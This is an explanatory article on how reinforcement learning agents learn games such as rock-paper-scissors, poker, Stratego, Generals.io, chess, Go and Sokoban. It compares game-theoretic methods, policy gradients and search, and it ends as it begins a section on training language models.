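In fictitious play, each player repeatedly plays the best reply to the other's average past strategy. If both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors, they play paper until it makes up enough of the average, then switch to scissors. Their latest choices keep changing, but their averages settle on playing each move a third of the time. In a large game, an agent can only approximate each best reply, using reinforcement learning, so every round requires solving a whole learning problem. Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP) is a version of fictitious play that uses neural networks.

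Double oracle keeps a list of strategies. It finds the equilibrium of the small game in which players may only choose from the list, computes the best reply to that equilibrium, adds that reply to the list, and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, starting with only rock, it adds paper. The equilibrium of the game with rock and paper is to play paper, so it then adds scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, which no other strategy can beat. A large game may need a huge number of strategies, and each one takes a full round of reinforcement learning. PSRO is the best-known version with neural networks.

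Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) updates a strategy using regrets, which measure how much better each alternative would have done, instead of computing best replies. Suppose a player loses with rock against paper. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. A common rule makes the next probabilities proportional to the accumulated regrets, here one third paper and two thirds scissors. In a game with many decisions, CFR does this separately at each information state, meaning everything the player knows at that point. It weights each regret by the chance that the game would have got there if the player had tried to reach it. The average strategy converges to an equilibrium, usually faster than with fictitious play or double oracle. But when an agent learns from sampled games instead of the whole game tree, the simplest correction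 for unlikely sequences of moves makes the regrets very noisy. ESCHER, a newer neural version, avoids that correction, but it has to collect data by acting uniformly at random, so it may rarely reach the situations that matter.

### Regularised policy gradients

Another approach is to stop the policy gradient from going round in circles. Samuel Sokota and colleagues published an algorithm for this in 2023, called magnetic mirror descent. At each decision, it chooses the new policy by solving

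$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

where $q(a)$ is the estimated return for action $a$, and KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first term favours actions with high returns. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed "magnet" policy ρ, with strength α, and the third keeps it close to the current policy. If the magnet chooses every action with equal probability, the solution is

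$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \left[\pi_t(a)\,e^{\eta q(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

With α = 0, this is ordinary self-play, which multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with its return. With α above 0, the exponent is below 1, which flattens the probabilities slightly after every update. These are the results in rock-paper-scissors with η = 1, starting from the earlier mixture:

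| Updates | α = 0: rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability | α = 0.2: rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.14, 0.62, 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.23, 0.48, 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.13, 0.12, 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.21 |

Both agents move from rock to paper to scissors, but the first spirals outwards and the second inwards. The magnet happens to be the equilibrium in this game, but in most games its pull shifts the result away from the equilibrium, so training has to weaken the pull gradually.

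PPO's advantages, entropy bonus and clipping are close equivalents of the three terms. The entropy bonus acts as a uniform magnet. For $n$ actions, the KL from that magnet equals $\ln n$ minus the policy's entropy, so penalising the KL is the same as rewarding entropy. This suggests that PPO may have failed in such games because researchers set the bonus too low, as they had in Hanabi.

### Seven thousand training runs

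*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) tested that idea. Earlier studies had usually used PPO as a weak baseline, and their comparisons were hard to interpret. Researchers either measured exploitability in tiny games, such as the popular test game Leduc Hold'em, which has 936 information states, or played their agents against each other in large games, where A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

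The team wrote software that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with between 6 and 27 million information states. One is Liar's Dice, in which players bluff about their dice. The other four are versions of noughts and crosses and of Hex (a game about connecting opposite sides of a board) in which players can't see each other's moves. A player who picks an occupied cell chooses again in two of these versions and loses the turn in the other two.

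The team compared seven algorithms:

| Type | Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generic policy gradient | PPO, PPG (a relative of PPO) and magnetic mirror descent | Lowest exploitability overall, and roughly equal to one another |
| Policy gradient designed for equilibria | R-NaD | Close in some games, usually worse |
| Fictitious play | NFSP | Close in some games, usually worse |
| Double oracle | PSRO | Mostly far behind, though some runs found an exact equilibrium in one game |
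| Regret minimisation | ESCHER | Far behind in every game |

The team randomly chose 50 settings for each algorithm, 350 in all. They tried every setting in every game with three random seeds, then retrained the best five for each combination of game and algorithm with ten new seeds, which brought the total to 7,000 runs. The second round matters because the best of 50 settings may have done well in the first by luck. The game-theoretic methods did not outperform the generic ones in either round, and head-to-head games produced similar results.

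The specialised methods therefore received the same tuning budget as the generic ones, which was true of few of the earlier comparisons in robotics or teamwork. The comparison still wasn't entirely neutral. Sokota is one of the paper's authors, and the generic methods started from an entropy setting that had already worked for magnetic mirror descent. Four of the five games are similar. The experiment tested one method from each game-theoretic family, although dozens of variants exist, and every run stopped after 10 million steps, when the algorithms still appeared to be improving. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say that they haven't established their hypothesis. The results are good evidence that PPO should be treated as a serious contender, but weaker evidence that no game-theoretic algorithm could beat it.

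### A better advantage estimate

PPO's standard advantage estimator is also noisy in these games. Fan and Farina (2026) illustrate this with matching pennies in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. One player secretly chooses heads or tails, then the other does, and the first player earns 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. At equilibrium the second player chooses at random, so the first player's choice makes no difference and its true advantage is zero. But with λ = 1, even a perfect value function leaves the standard estimate at +1 or −1, depending on the second player's choice. In most single-agent tasks, this noise fades as the policy becomes more certain, but here it persists because a good policy has to stay random.

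The proposed fix uses a network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The value of a situation is the average of $Q$ over the policy's own probabilities, and the new estimate is

$$\hat{A}_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) + \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \left[r_{t+l} + \gamma V(s_{t+l+1}) - Q(s_{t+l},a_{t+l})\right]$$

The bracket compares what happened after each action with the prediction for that action, so a random choice no longer counts as a prediction error. In matching pennies, every term is zero. If the predictions are poor, their errors replace the noise that the method removes.

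Fan and Farina otherwise kept PPO's clipped objective and a penalty that favours random policies. On three of the games where exact exploitability is available, their method ended with over 15% lower exploitability than every baseline, including PPO and magnetic mirror descent, and used about 5% more computation. One baseline's value function was also given the hidden information during training, so that information doesn't explain the difference. Fan and Farina did not compare their method with the game-theoretic algorithms on these games. Gabriele Farina also co-wrote the 7,000-run study. The result refines the case for policy gradients, since their method makes one part of the learning rule a little more specialised.

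### StarCraft II: imitation and a league

In games as large as StarCraft II, nobody can compute exploitability, so developers have to judge agents by their match results. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in August 2019, which placed it above 99.8% of ranked players. It was trained very differently from OpenAI Five, although both learned with a form of policy gradient.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games. David Silver of DeepMind compared finding a new strategy without such games to looking for a needle in a haystack. Reinforcement learning then improved the policy, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. The agents trained in a league that grew as saved copies of them were added. Main agents played against themselves and the rest of the league. Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses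 shared by the whole population. The design resembles fictitious play and double oracle in training agents against a chosen mixture of past policies.

DeepMind ran ablations of the system's components on only one map and one match-up. Agents trained without human data did far worse, and adding exploiters to the league made the main agents stronger. Agents trained by plain self-play were rated nearly as high as those that also trained against past opponents, but they were more likely to forget how to beat old strategies. An agent can therefore have a high rating and still be weak against particular opponents.

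Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in 2019 that AlphaStar's first wins had taken a fair amount of problem-specific effort, and that general-purpose methods weren't quite ready for StarCraft. The ablations support him on human data at the scale DeepMind tested. They don't show whether a generic method would catch up with much more training, as the Dota agents rewarded only for winning partly did. The league also didn't remove every weakness. One professional reported that AlphaStar lost a game to an unusual army of only air units.

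### Poker: the case for regret minimisation

Game-theoretic methods have been most successful in poker. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) made it possible to solve two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. In the harder no-limit version, Libratus and DeepStack defeated professionals by combining regret minimisation with search that refined their strategy during each hand.

This kind of search has to cover every hand each player might hold, given what everyone has seen. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible two-card hands, but the computation required grows with the amount of hidden information. Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

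Policy gradients have begun to do reasonably well in poker too. Fan and Farina trained their version of PPO on two-player no-limit hold'em for 63 hours on four graphics cards. It then played a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program based on CFR, and won 0.033 ± 0.019 big blinds per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.) The margin is too small to be decisive, but the network used no search and no fixed set of raise sizes. The only restriction they mention is that the fifth raise in a betting round had to be all-in. Beating Slumbot is also weaker evidence than beating professionals, as Libratus and DeepStack did, so CFR with search still has the better record in poker.

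Search can also work with far more hidden information than poker has. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents a program that beat the best human players at Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can reach. Its search method reduces the problem by not requiring both players to agree on which positions are possible. So poker-style methods are not the only alternative to a plain policy gradient.

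### Stratego: DeepNash and Ataraxos

A Stratego player wins by capturing the opponent's flag, and learns what an enemy piece is only when the two sides fight. Search looked impractical with so much hidden information, so DeepMind built DeepNash without it. DeepNash used R-NaD, the equilibrium method from the 7,000-run comparison. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes R-NaD as a cycle in which the algorithm penalises policies that stray from a reference policy, learns to play this changed game, and uses the solution to update the reference.

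Google DeepMind (2022) announced that DeepNash had reached the all-time top three on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built a rival program called Ataraxos, give two reasons to discount that ranking. Most strong players had already left the site. The opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly.

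| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2 to 3 months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated training cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Search during play | None | About 1.3 seconds a move |
| Online or match record | 42 wins in 50 games on Gravon | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against Pim Niemeijer |
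| World championship visitors | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

Niemeijer has won four world championships and had also beaten DeepNash. Ataraxos and DeepNash never played each other, because DeepMind told Sokota's team that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The estimate of DeepNash's cost comes from the rival team and relies on one DeepNash author's memory of how long training took, but the cost difference is far too large for this to matter. Part of the difference comes from a much faster simulator and newer hardware. Ataraxos also needed about 30 times fewer games, so its learning was more efficient.

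Ataraxos learned by self-play from random weights, with a policy gradient that combined PPO's clipping with the KL penalties of magnetic mirror descent. Its designers started with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduced both together. The agent stayed weak if they reduced the regularisation too slowly, but if they reduced it too fast, the agent improved quickly, then soon became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. They also trained only on the moves with the largest estimated advantages, which made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast and, to their surprise, produced a stronger player.

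The rest of the system is more specialised. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. A third, the belief network, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible positions from the belief network, plays each candidate move forward with the policy controlling both sides, and averages the predicted results. It then makes one more regularised policy update for that decision only.

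Search raised Ataraxos's rating on Elo, which like TrueSkill is computed from results, from 2,095 to 2,218. That difference corresponds to scoring about 67% against the version without search. Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is a flawed measure in Stratego, because the randomness in good play makes differences in skill look smaller. Search also needs to stay close to the learned policy. Removing the penalty for departing from it lowered the rating to 1,733, because the search exploited quirks of its own policy that other opponents didn't share.

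The match with Niemeijer used search throughout, so it doesn't show whether the network alone could have beaten him. There is better evidence from Barrage, a faster version of the game with eight pieces each. There the network alone won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players:

| Opponent in Barrage | Search | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, ranked 4th | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
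| Sébastien Crot, ranked 3rd | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked 1st | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked 1st | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The 26–21 result is close enough to be luck, but the other two series are stronger evidence. Self-play alone seems to have been enough for top-level Barrage, and search made the program's lead over the best player clearer. Niemeijer also had 50 games to study the program's style before it began to search.

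The same approach did well in other games. In Hanabi, search improved the average score most in large teams, and a five-player team reached 24.4 out of 25. In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which one player faces two others, the network beat the previous best program even without search. The design of Ataraxos is therefore not specific to Stratego, but it is made for games with hidden information and is not plain PPO.

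### Generals.io: PPO with a win-or-lose reward

Generals.io is a cleaner test of the learning rule, because a recent program for it used no search, league, human games or extra rewards. It is an online strategy game on a grid up to 23 cells wide. Each player starts with one base, called a general, and wins by capturing the opponent's. Armies grow over time, and players can capture neutral castles to produce more troops. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and troops. Both players move at once, in half-second turns.

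In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a 15-million-parameter transformer with PPO for seven days on four GPUs. The agent received a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. It played only against its current self, whereas OpenAI Five played some of its games against older versions. Training covered about 40 billion turns, which would take over 600 years at normal speed.

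Self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average, and the team didn't discount the final reward. Because the advantage estimator used λ = 0.9, the agent must have relied mainly on its learned value function, as in Dota, to connect a move with a result hundreds of turns later.

The team then entered one fixed version of the agent on the public ladder for two months. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings:

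| Opponent | Won–lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rated games in the two months | 946–201 | 82.5% |
| People rated 100 or above | 110–48 | 69.6% |
| Mithraaaa, one of the two highest-rated people | 189–67 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu, the other | 32–18 | 64.0% |
| Human.exe, a hand-written program | 13–0 | 100% |
| zero v3, an earlier learned agent | 22–1 | 95.7% |

The records against the two strongest people include 15 games played after the two months. The 32–18 score is only modestly convincing by itself, since a player would win at least 32 of 50 games against an equal opponent about 3% of the time. The 189–67 record against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, leaves little doubt.

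### Earlier agents and the effect of shaping

Other researchers had already tried specialised methods on Generals.io. In 2018, a hierarchical self-play agent won 77% of its games against a program called Flobot, but Human.exe beats both nearly every time. Matej Straka and Martin Schmid's own earlier agent, zero v3, learned from expert games and shaped rewards, and trained in a population of three models. It reached the top 25 on the ladder and won 54.8% of its games against Human.exe.

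The new agent shows that hierarchy, imitation and a population weren't necessary in this game. They may still have been useful to the older agent, which had a much slower simulator. The new simulator ran about 78 times as fast on the same processors, and thousands of times as fast on a GPU. A hierarchical agent with the same amount of experience might also have done well.

Straka and colleagues tested reward shaping by training four agents on the win-or-lose reward alone and four with extra potential-based rewards for having more land and troops than the opponent. After 24 hours on one GPU each, the agents with the extra rewards led by an average of 150 Elo points. After 48 hours the lead was 90 points.

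The results varied widely around this average. By 48 hours, the unshaped agent had caught up in two of the four pairs, while the shaped agent was still ahead by 152 and 219 points in the other two. The team suspects that the gap would narrow further with roughly ten times as much experience, which is what the final agent had. That is plausible, since potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but the experiment was too short to confirm it. The experiment does show that shaping can save a lot of training even when an agent can learn without it.

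Two general additions also helped. As with Ataraxos, training only on the moves with the largest advantages (a quarter of all moves in the final agent) made each round much faster, and after 24 hours agents trained this way were 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of those trained on every move. The team also deployed a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training rounds instead of the latest weights. The average was 32 Elo points stronger at the end of training, perhaps because it could still handle opponents that the latest version no longer met. If so, averaging provides part of the benefit of a league with very little extra computation, although it averages weights rather than strategies and has none of fictitious play's guarantees.

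### What people still designed

The win-or-lose reward alone was too rare for the agent to start learning from, because an untrained agent almost never finds a general at least 17 steps away. The team therefore began with the two generals 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in five stages. The agent advanced to the next stage whenever it won at least 60% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. Self-play avoids rare rewards only if games end in a win, and without the shorter distances most early games would have ended in a draw when time ran out.

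The interface also stored past observations for the network, which had no recurrent memory like OpenAI Five's LSTM. The program kept a map of every castle, mountain and general the agent had seen, along with the last known size of each enemy army and how long ago the agent had seen it. The network also received the last 512 values of the opponent's land and troop totals, and an input showing how soon the next 50-turn bonus of troops was due. Someone who knew the game chose these inputs, and no ablation shows how well the agent would have done without them.

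The network still had to infer hidden information from its inputs. In 2,048 self-play games, the team examined one attention head, a part of the transformer that determines which areas of the board influence a calculation. After the armies had met but before the enemy general was visible, the head's strongest focus was on the correct 3 × 3 block of cells 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. This suggests that the agent had learned to estimate the general's position without a separate belief network like the one in Ataraxos. The team chose this head because it tracked the general best, and doesn't claim that the head influenced the agent's decisions.

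### Does beating people show low exploitability?

A match gives only a lower bound on a program's exploitability. If an opponent wins 0.2 points a game on average, playing each seat equally often, the program's exploitability is at least 0.2. If every opponent loses, a better one might still win. For example, a program that always plays rock wins an average of 0.15 points a game against a crowd that plays rock 35% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 40%, even though its exploitability is 1, the maximum.

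A match is stronger evidence of a policy's strength when its opponents search harder for weaknesses. Niemeijer had 20 games over three weeks, knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and earned extra money for every win or draw. His 15–1 defeat is therefore more informative than DeepNash's results on Gravon. Mithraaaa played the same Generals.io policy 256 times and never found a way to beat it regularly. The policy's 67 losses don't reveal a flaw by themselves, because a player in a game with hidden information can make the right decision and still lose.

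Visitors beat OpenAI's duelling bot with simple tricks soon after it defeated the top professional, which is a reason not to read too much into results like these. A stricter test is to freeze a policy and train another agent only to beat it, much like AlphaStar's exploiters. That agent can try millions of strategies, but even if it fails, a winning strategy may still exist. The exploitability calculation in the five smaller games covers every possible reply, and the best policy gradients were usually still somewhat exploitable after 10 million steps. The records in Stratego and Generals.io show that these policies are very hard for people to beat, but not that they are close to a Nash equilibrium.

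## Search: what a trained policy can and cannot do without it

Ataraxos and the best poker programs search before they act, while the Generals.io agent plays the move its network recommends. Search is easier in chess and Go, where both players see the whole board and a program can work out exactly which position each move leads to. Go also seemed to need search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that such games require "precise and sophisticated lookahead". Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned without human games, but it relied on search throughout its training.

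### How AlphaZero uses search twice

AlphaGo Zero and its successor, AlphaZero, use Monte Carlo tree search. A neural network guides the search by giving a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the result. Before each move, the program runs hundreds of simulations, each in three steps:

1. From the current position, it follows moves it has already explored, each time choosing the one with the highest $Q + U$. $Q$ is the average value of the positions found so far beyond that move. $U$ is a bonus proportional to $P/(1+N)$, where $P$ is the network's probability for the move and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it.
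2. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position once.
3. The program updates $Q$ and $N$ for every move along the path.

AlphaZero's search starts with the moves the network rates as most promising and shifts towards those that lead to better results. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move the search has tried most often.

During training, the search has a second use. The share of simulations spent on each move becomes a set of probabilities π, and the network learns to reproduce them by minimising

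$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

Here $z$ is the final result of the game, $v$ is the network's prediction of it, and $p$ is the network's move probabilities. The last term discourages large weights. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3, but the search finds a strong reply to A and spends 720 of its 800 simulations on B. The target is then 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The middle term starts at 1.12 and would fall to 0.33 if the network matched the target. A better network makes the next search stronger.

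A policy gradient learns only from the moves an agent plays, and in a game with a single reward at the end, that signal is very noisy. Search provides a target for every legal move in every position, but 800 simulations need about 800 network evaluations, while a plain policy needs one. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. On the same hardware, a learner without search could have played hundreds of times as many games, but neither paper compares the two approaches.

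### One algorithm for several games

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe AlphaZero as fully generic in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They trained separate networks for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but changed only one setting between games, which scaled the random exploration to the number of legal moves. AlphaZero won 28 games against the chess program Stockfish and drew the other 72, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It also beat a champion shogi program by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong in such games.

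Tree search is still a specialised method, because it was designed for one kind of difficulty and works only where a program can simulate the consequences of its moves. AlphaZero needs the exact rules to determine which position follows each move and whether the game has ended. DeepMind's later program MuZero matched AlphaZero without being given the rules by learning its own model of each game, but it also used tree search. In Dota, tree search would mean simulating hundreds of possible futures several times a second, with most of the enemy's actions hidden.

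### How much search adds in Go

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055. The Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, though nobody could check a prediction that extreme.

Without search, the network was still a good player. It was rated within 100 Elo points of the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 using search. But this rating shows only how much strength is lost by removing search during play. The network had learned from search throughout training, so its rating may be weak evidence of what PPO could achieve in Go.

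For the original AlphaGo, DeepMind trained a network to imitate human players and then improved it with a policy gradient. AlphaGo Zero dropped both steps and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule, because Silver and colleagues also changed the network's design in two ways and found that each change added about 600 Elo points.

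### Trading training for search in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 agents to play ordinary Hex, in which both players see every move. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. For agents between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. An agent with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games.

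Jones then varied the amount of search during play. On the largest board, an agent with ten times as much training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. At that rate, an agent that normally searches 64 positions per move would need about 34 times as much training compute to play equally well without search.

Whether compute is better used for training or for search depends on how much the agent will play, because training happens once and search uses compute at every move. A program that will play millions of games may be better off with more training, while search makes more sense for a few important matches.

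Every agent in the study trained with a 64-position search, so the exchange rate doesn't show what would happen if search were removed from training. The rate may also differ between games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength grew more slowly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago than it had in Hex.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network that reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. They also ran a tournament between their network and several chess programs, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero:

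| Player | Source of training | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | Self-play with search | None | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, position values only | Self-play with search | None | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Self-play with search | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | Self-play with search | None | 2,292 | 88.6% |
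| Leela, position values only | Self-play with search | None | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Self-play with search | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| 270-million-parameter network | Stockfish's evaluations | None | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | Not comparable | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The 270-million-parameter network learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations of every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, rather than learning by reinforcement learning. The evaluations would have taken about 24 years if run one at a time. Stockfish evaluates moves by searching, so much of the network's ability came from search done before it was trained. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used a newer version of Stockfish in the same way.

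The grandmaster rating also needs some qualification, because the network was rated only 2,299 against other programs on Lichess. It sometimes played aimlessly in completely winning positions, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all five looked almost certain to win.

Leela's networks are more relevant, since they learned by self-play. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a newer one called BT4 plays at grandmaster level using only its move probabilities. But BT4 also learned from games in which tree search chose the moves. Grandmaster-level chess evidently doesn't require search during play, but none of these networks shows that an agent could learn to play that well without search during training.

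### Sokoban: learning to plan without a model

Better evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an agent could learn to plan with no model of the game and no search, in training or in play.

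They used a standard policy gradient method with a value function. The network, called DRC, had three layers of convolutional LSTM, which keep a separate memory for each part of the board. It ran through these layers three times before every move. The rivals included ordinary networks and three whose structure imitated a planning method:

| Network | Type | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
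|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | Convolutional, with memory | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Convolutional, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| Simple convolutional network | Convolutional, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Imagines future moves | 21% | 84% |
| Ordinary LSTM | Memory not arranged by position | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Built like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Built like a path-planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

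All the generic networks except the ordinary LSTM beat all three planning networks. Even the 90% that I2A solved in its original paper, under somewhat different conditions, would leave it behind those generic networks.

DRC also improved when it was given extra computation before its first move. Guez and colleagues made it wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the network kept running while the board stayed the same. Its results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%, whereas the ordinary LSTM didn't benefit. We would expect this from an agent that plans before moving, but it doesn't show what the network computes during the extra steps.

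### Finding and changing the plan

The researchers who predicted OpenAI Five's attacks from its hidden state didn't report editing that state. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC network, predicted its moves from its hidden state, and edited that state.

They trained simple linear probes to predict, for each square, which way a box would next move from it. The probes identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The team then edited the hidden state $h$ to make a probe predict a different direction. If $w$ is the vector of the probe's weights, the smallest edit that raises its output to a chosen level α is

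$$h' = h + \frac{w}{\|w\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - w\cdot h)$$

For example, if the output for "up" is 5 and α is 30, the edit moves the hidden state along $w$ just far enough to raise that output by 25. The team also set the outputs for the other directions to zero.

The box then moved in the new direction 49% of the time. Many failures came from edits that would have left a box stuck. When the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the success rate rose to 82.5%. Similar edits to the player's predicted movements worked only 7% of the time, so the network seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes. These experiments are much stronger evidence of planning than prediction alone, because changing the represented plan changed what the agent did.

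The experiments also help explain why waiting improves performance, since the represented plan became longer and more accurate during the extra steps. The agent had apparently learned to give itself extra time to plan even without forced waiting. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plans were worse than usual when it began to circle, and they improved about 60% faster than at comparable moments. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles.

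Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion about the same type of agent. They used probes to find planned movements, followed how the plans formed, and then changed the agent's route by editing its hidden state on 200 hand-made levels. The two studies are not fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found that particular parts of the hidden state directly represent the directions in which the player and boxes are likely to move.

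It is less clear whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues compare its method to a search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal in parallel. Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly, as generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network stored a value for each plan. They suspect, with low confidence, that it gradually improves a single plan. An agent may therefore learn to plan without anything like AlphaZero's tree search.

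### Where search is worth its cost

Search remains the best way to play chess. Stockfish and Leela, both of which use search, were rated 3,652 and 3,444 on a leading computer chess list in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

A rough calculation suggests that search also uses computation more efficiently in chess. Computation per move can be estimated by multiplying a network's parameters by the number of times it is run. The network trained on Stockfish's evaluations has 270 million parameters and judges about 30 legal moves separately, which gives about 8 billion. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters and runs 400 simulations, which gives about 11 billion. The two therefore use broadly similar amounts of computation per move, but AlphaZero was rated 171 points higher. This estimate ignores differences in training and network design,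 which can matter just as much. For example, Leela's position values alone, without search, came within 52 points of AlphaZero with search.

In Sokoban, the choice between a trained network alone and one combined with search depends on how many levels the agent has to solve. On the hardest set, a larger DRC network solved 80% of levels in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% in ten hours. The network alone is much faster for most levels, and search is worthwhile for those it can't solve. But search doesn't always perform better, even in a puzzle with simple rules. Bush and colleagues note that DRC agents have outperformed MuZero, which uses tree search, in Sokoban.

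### Is the Sokoban network a special architecture?

DRC's learning rule was generic, but its architecture is harder to classify. Guez and colleagues built it from standard parts and gave it no search tree or simulator. Outside Sokoban, it also set record scores on three of five Atari games chosen because they seemed to need planning. But the researchers designed it to repeat its calculations before acting, and its memory has the same two-dimensional layout as the puzzle. The ordinary LSTM, which lacked that layout, did much worse and gained nothing from extra time.

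The repetition within each move was not essential. A version with nine layers and no repetition learned more slowly but eventually solved 94% of medium-difficulty levels, against 91.5% for the original design. It also solved 80% of the hardest levels. Even the ResNet, which can't carry a plan from one move to the next, solved 96% of ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues report that they found a plan inside a ResNet and that the plan affected the network's actions. DRC's architecture is somewhat specialised for grid puzzles, but it mostly made learning faster and helped with the last few per cent of levels.

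## Language models: mathematics, programming and interactive puzzles

The Dota and Sokoban agents started with random weights, but a large language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. It has therefore processed many worked solutions, proofs and programs before reinforcement learning begins.

Researchers still had good reason to expect hard mathematics and programming to need special methods, because a solution can run to thousands of tokens and one mistake can ruin it. They tried reward models that score each step, tree search borrowed from AlphaZero, formal languages in which a computer can verify a proof, and hand-designed procedures for choosing among thousands of candidate answers. The generic alternative is to sample a whole answer from the model, check only the result, and update the model with a policy gradient.

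### Comparing answers within a group

A language model is already a policy, with the text so far as its observation and the next token as its action. PPO can train it but needs a value network, which is usually about as large as the language model. The value network must predict from a half-written solution whether the final answer will be right, which is difficult partly because the language model may still correct a mistake by starting again.

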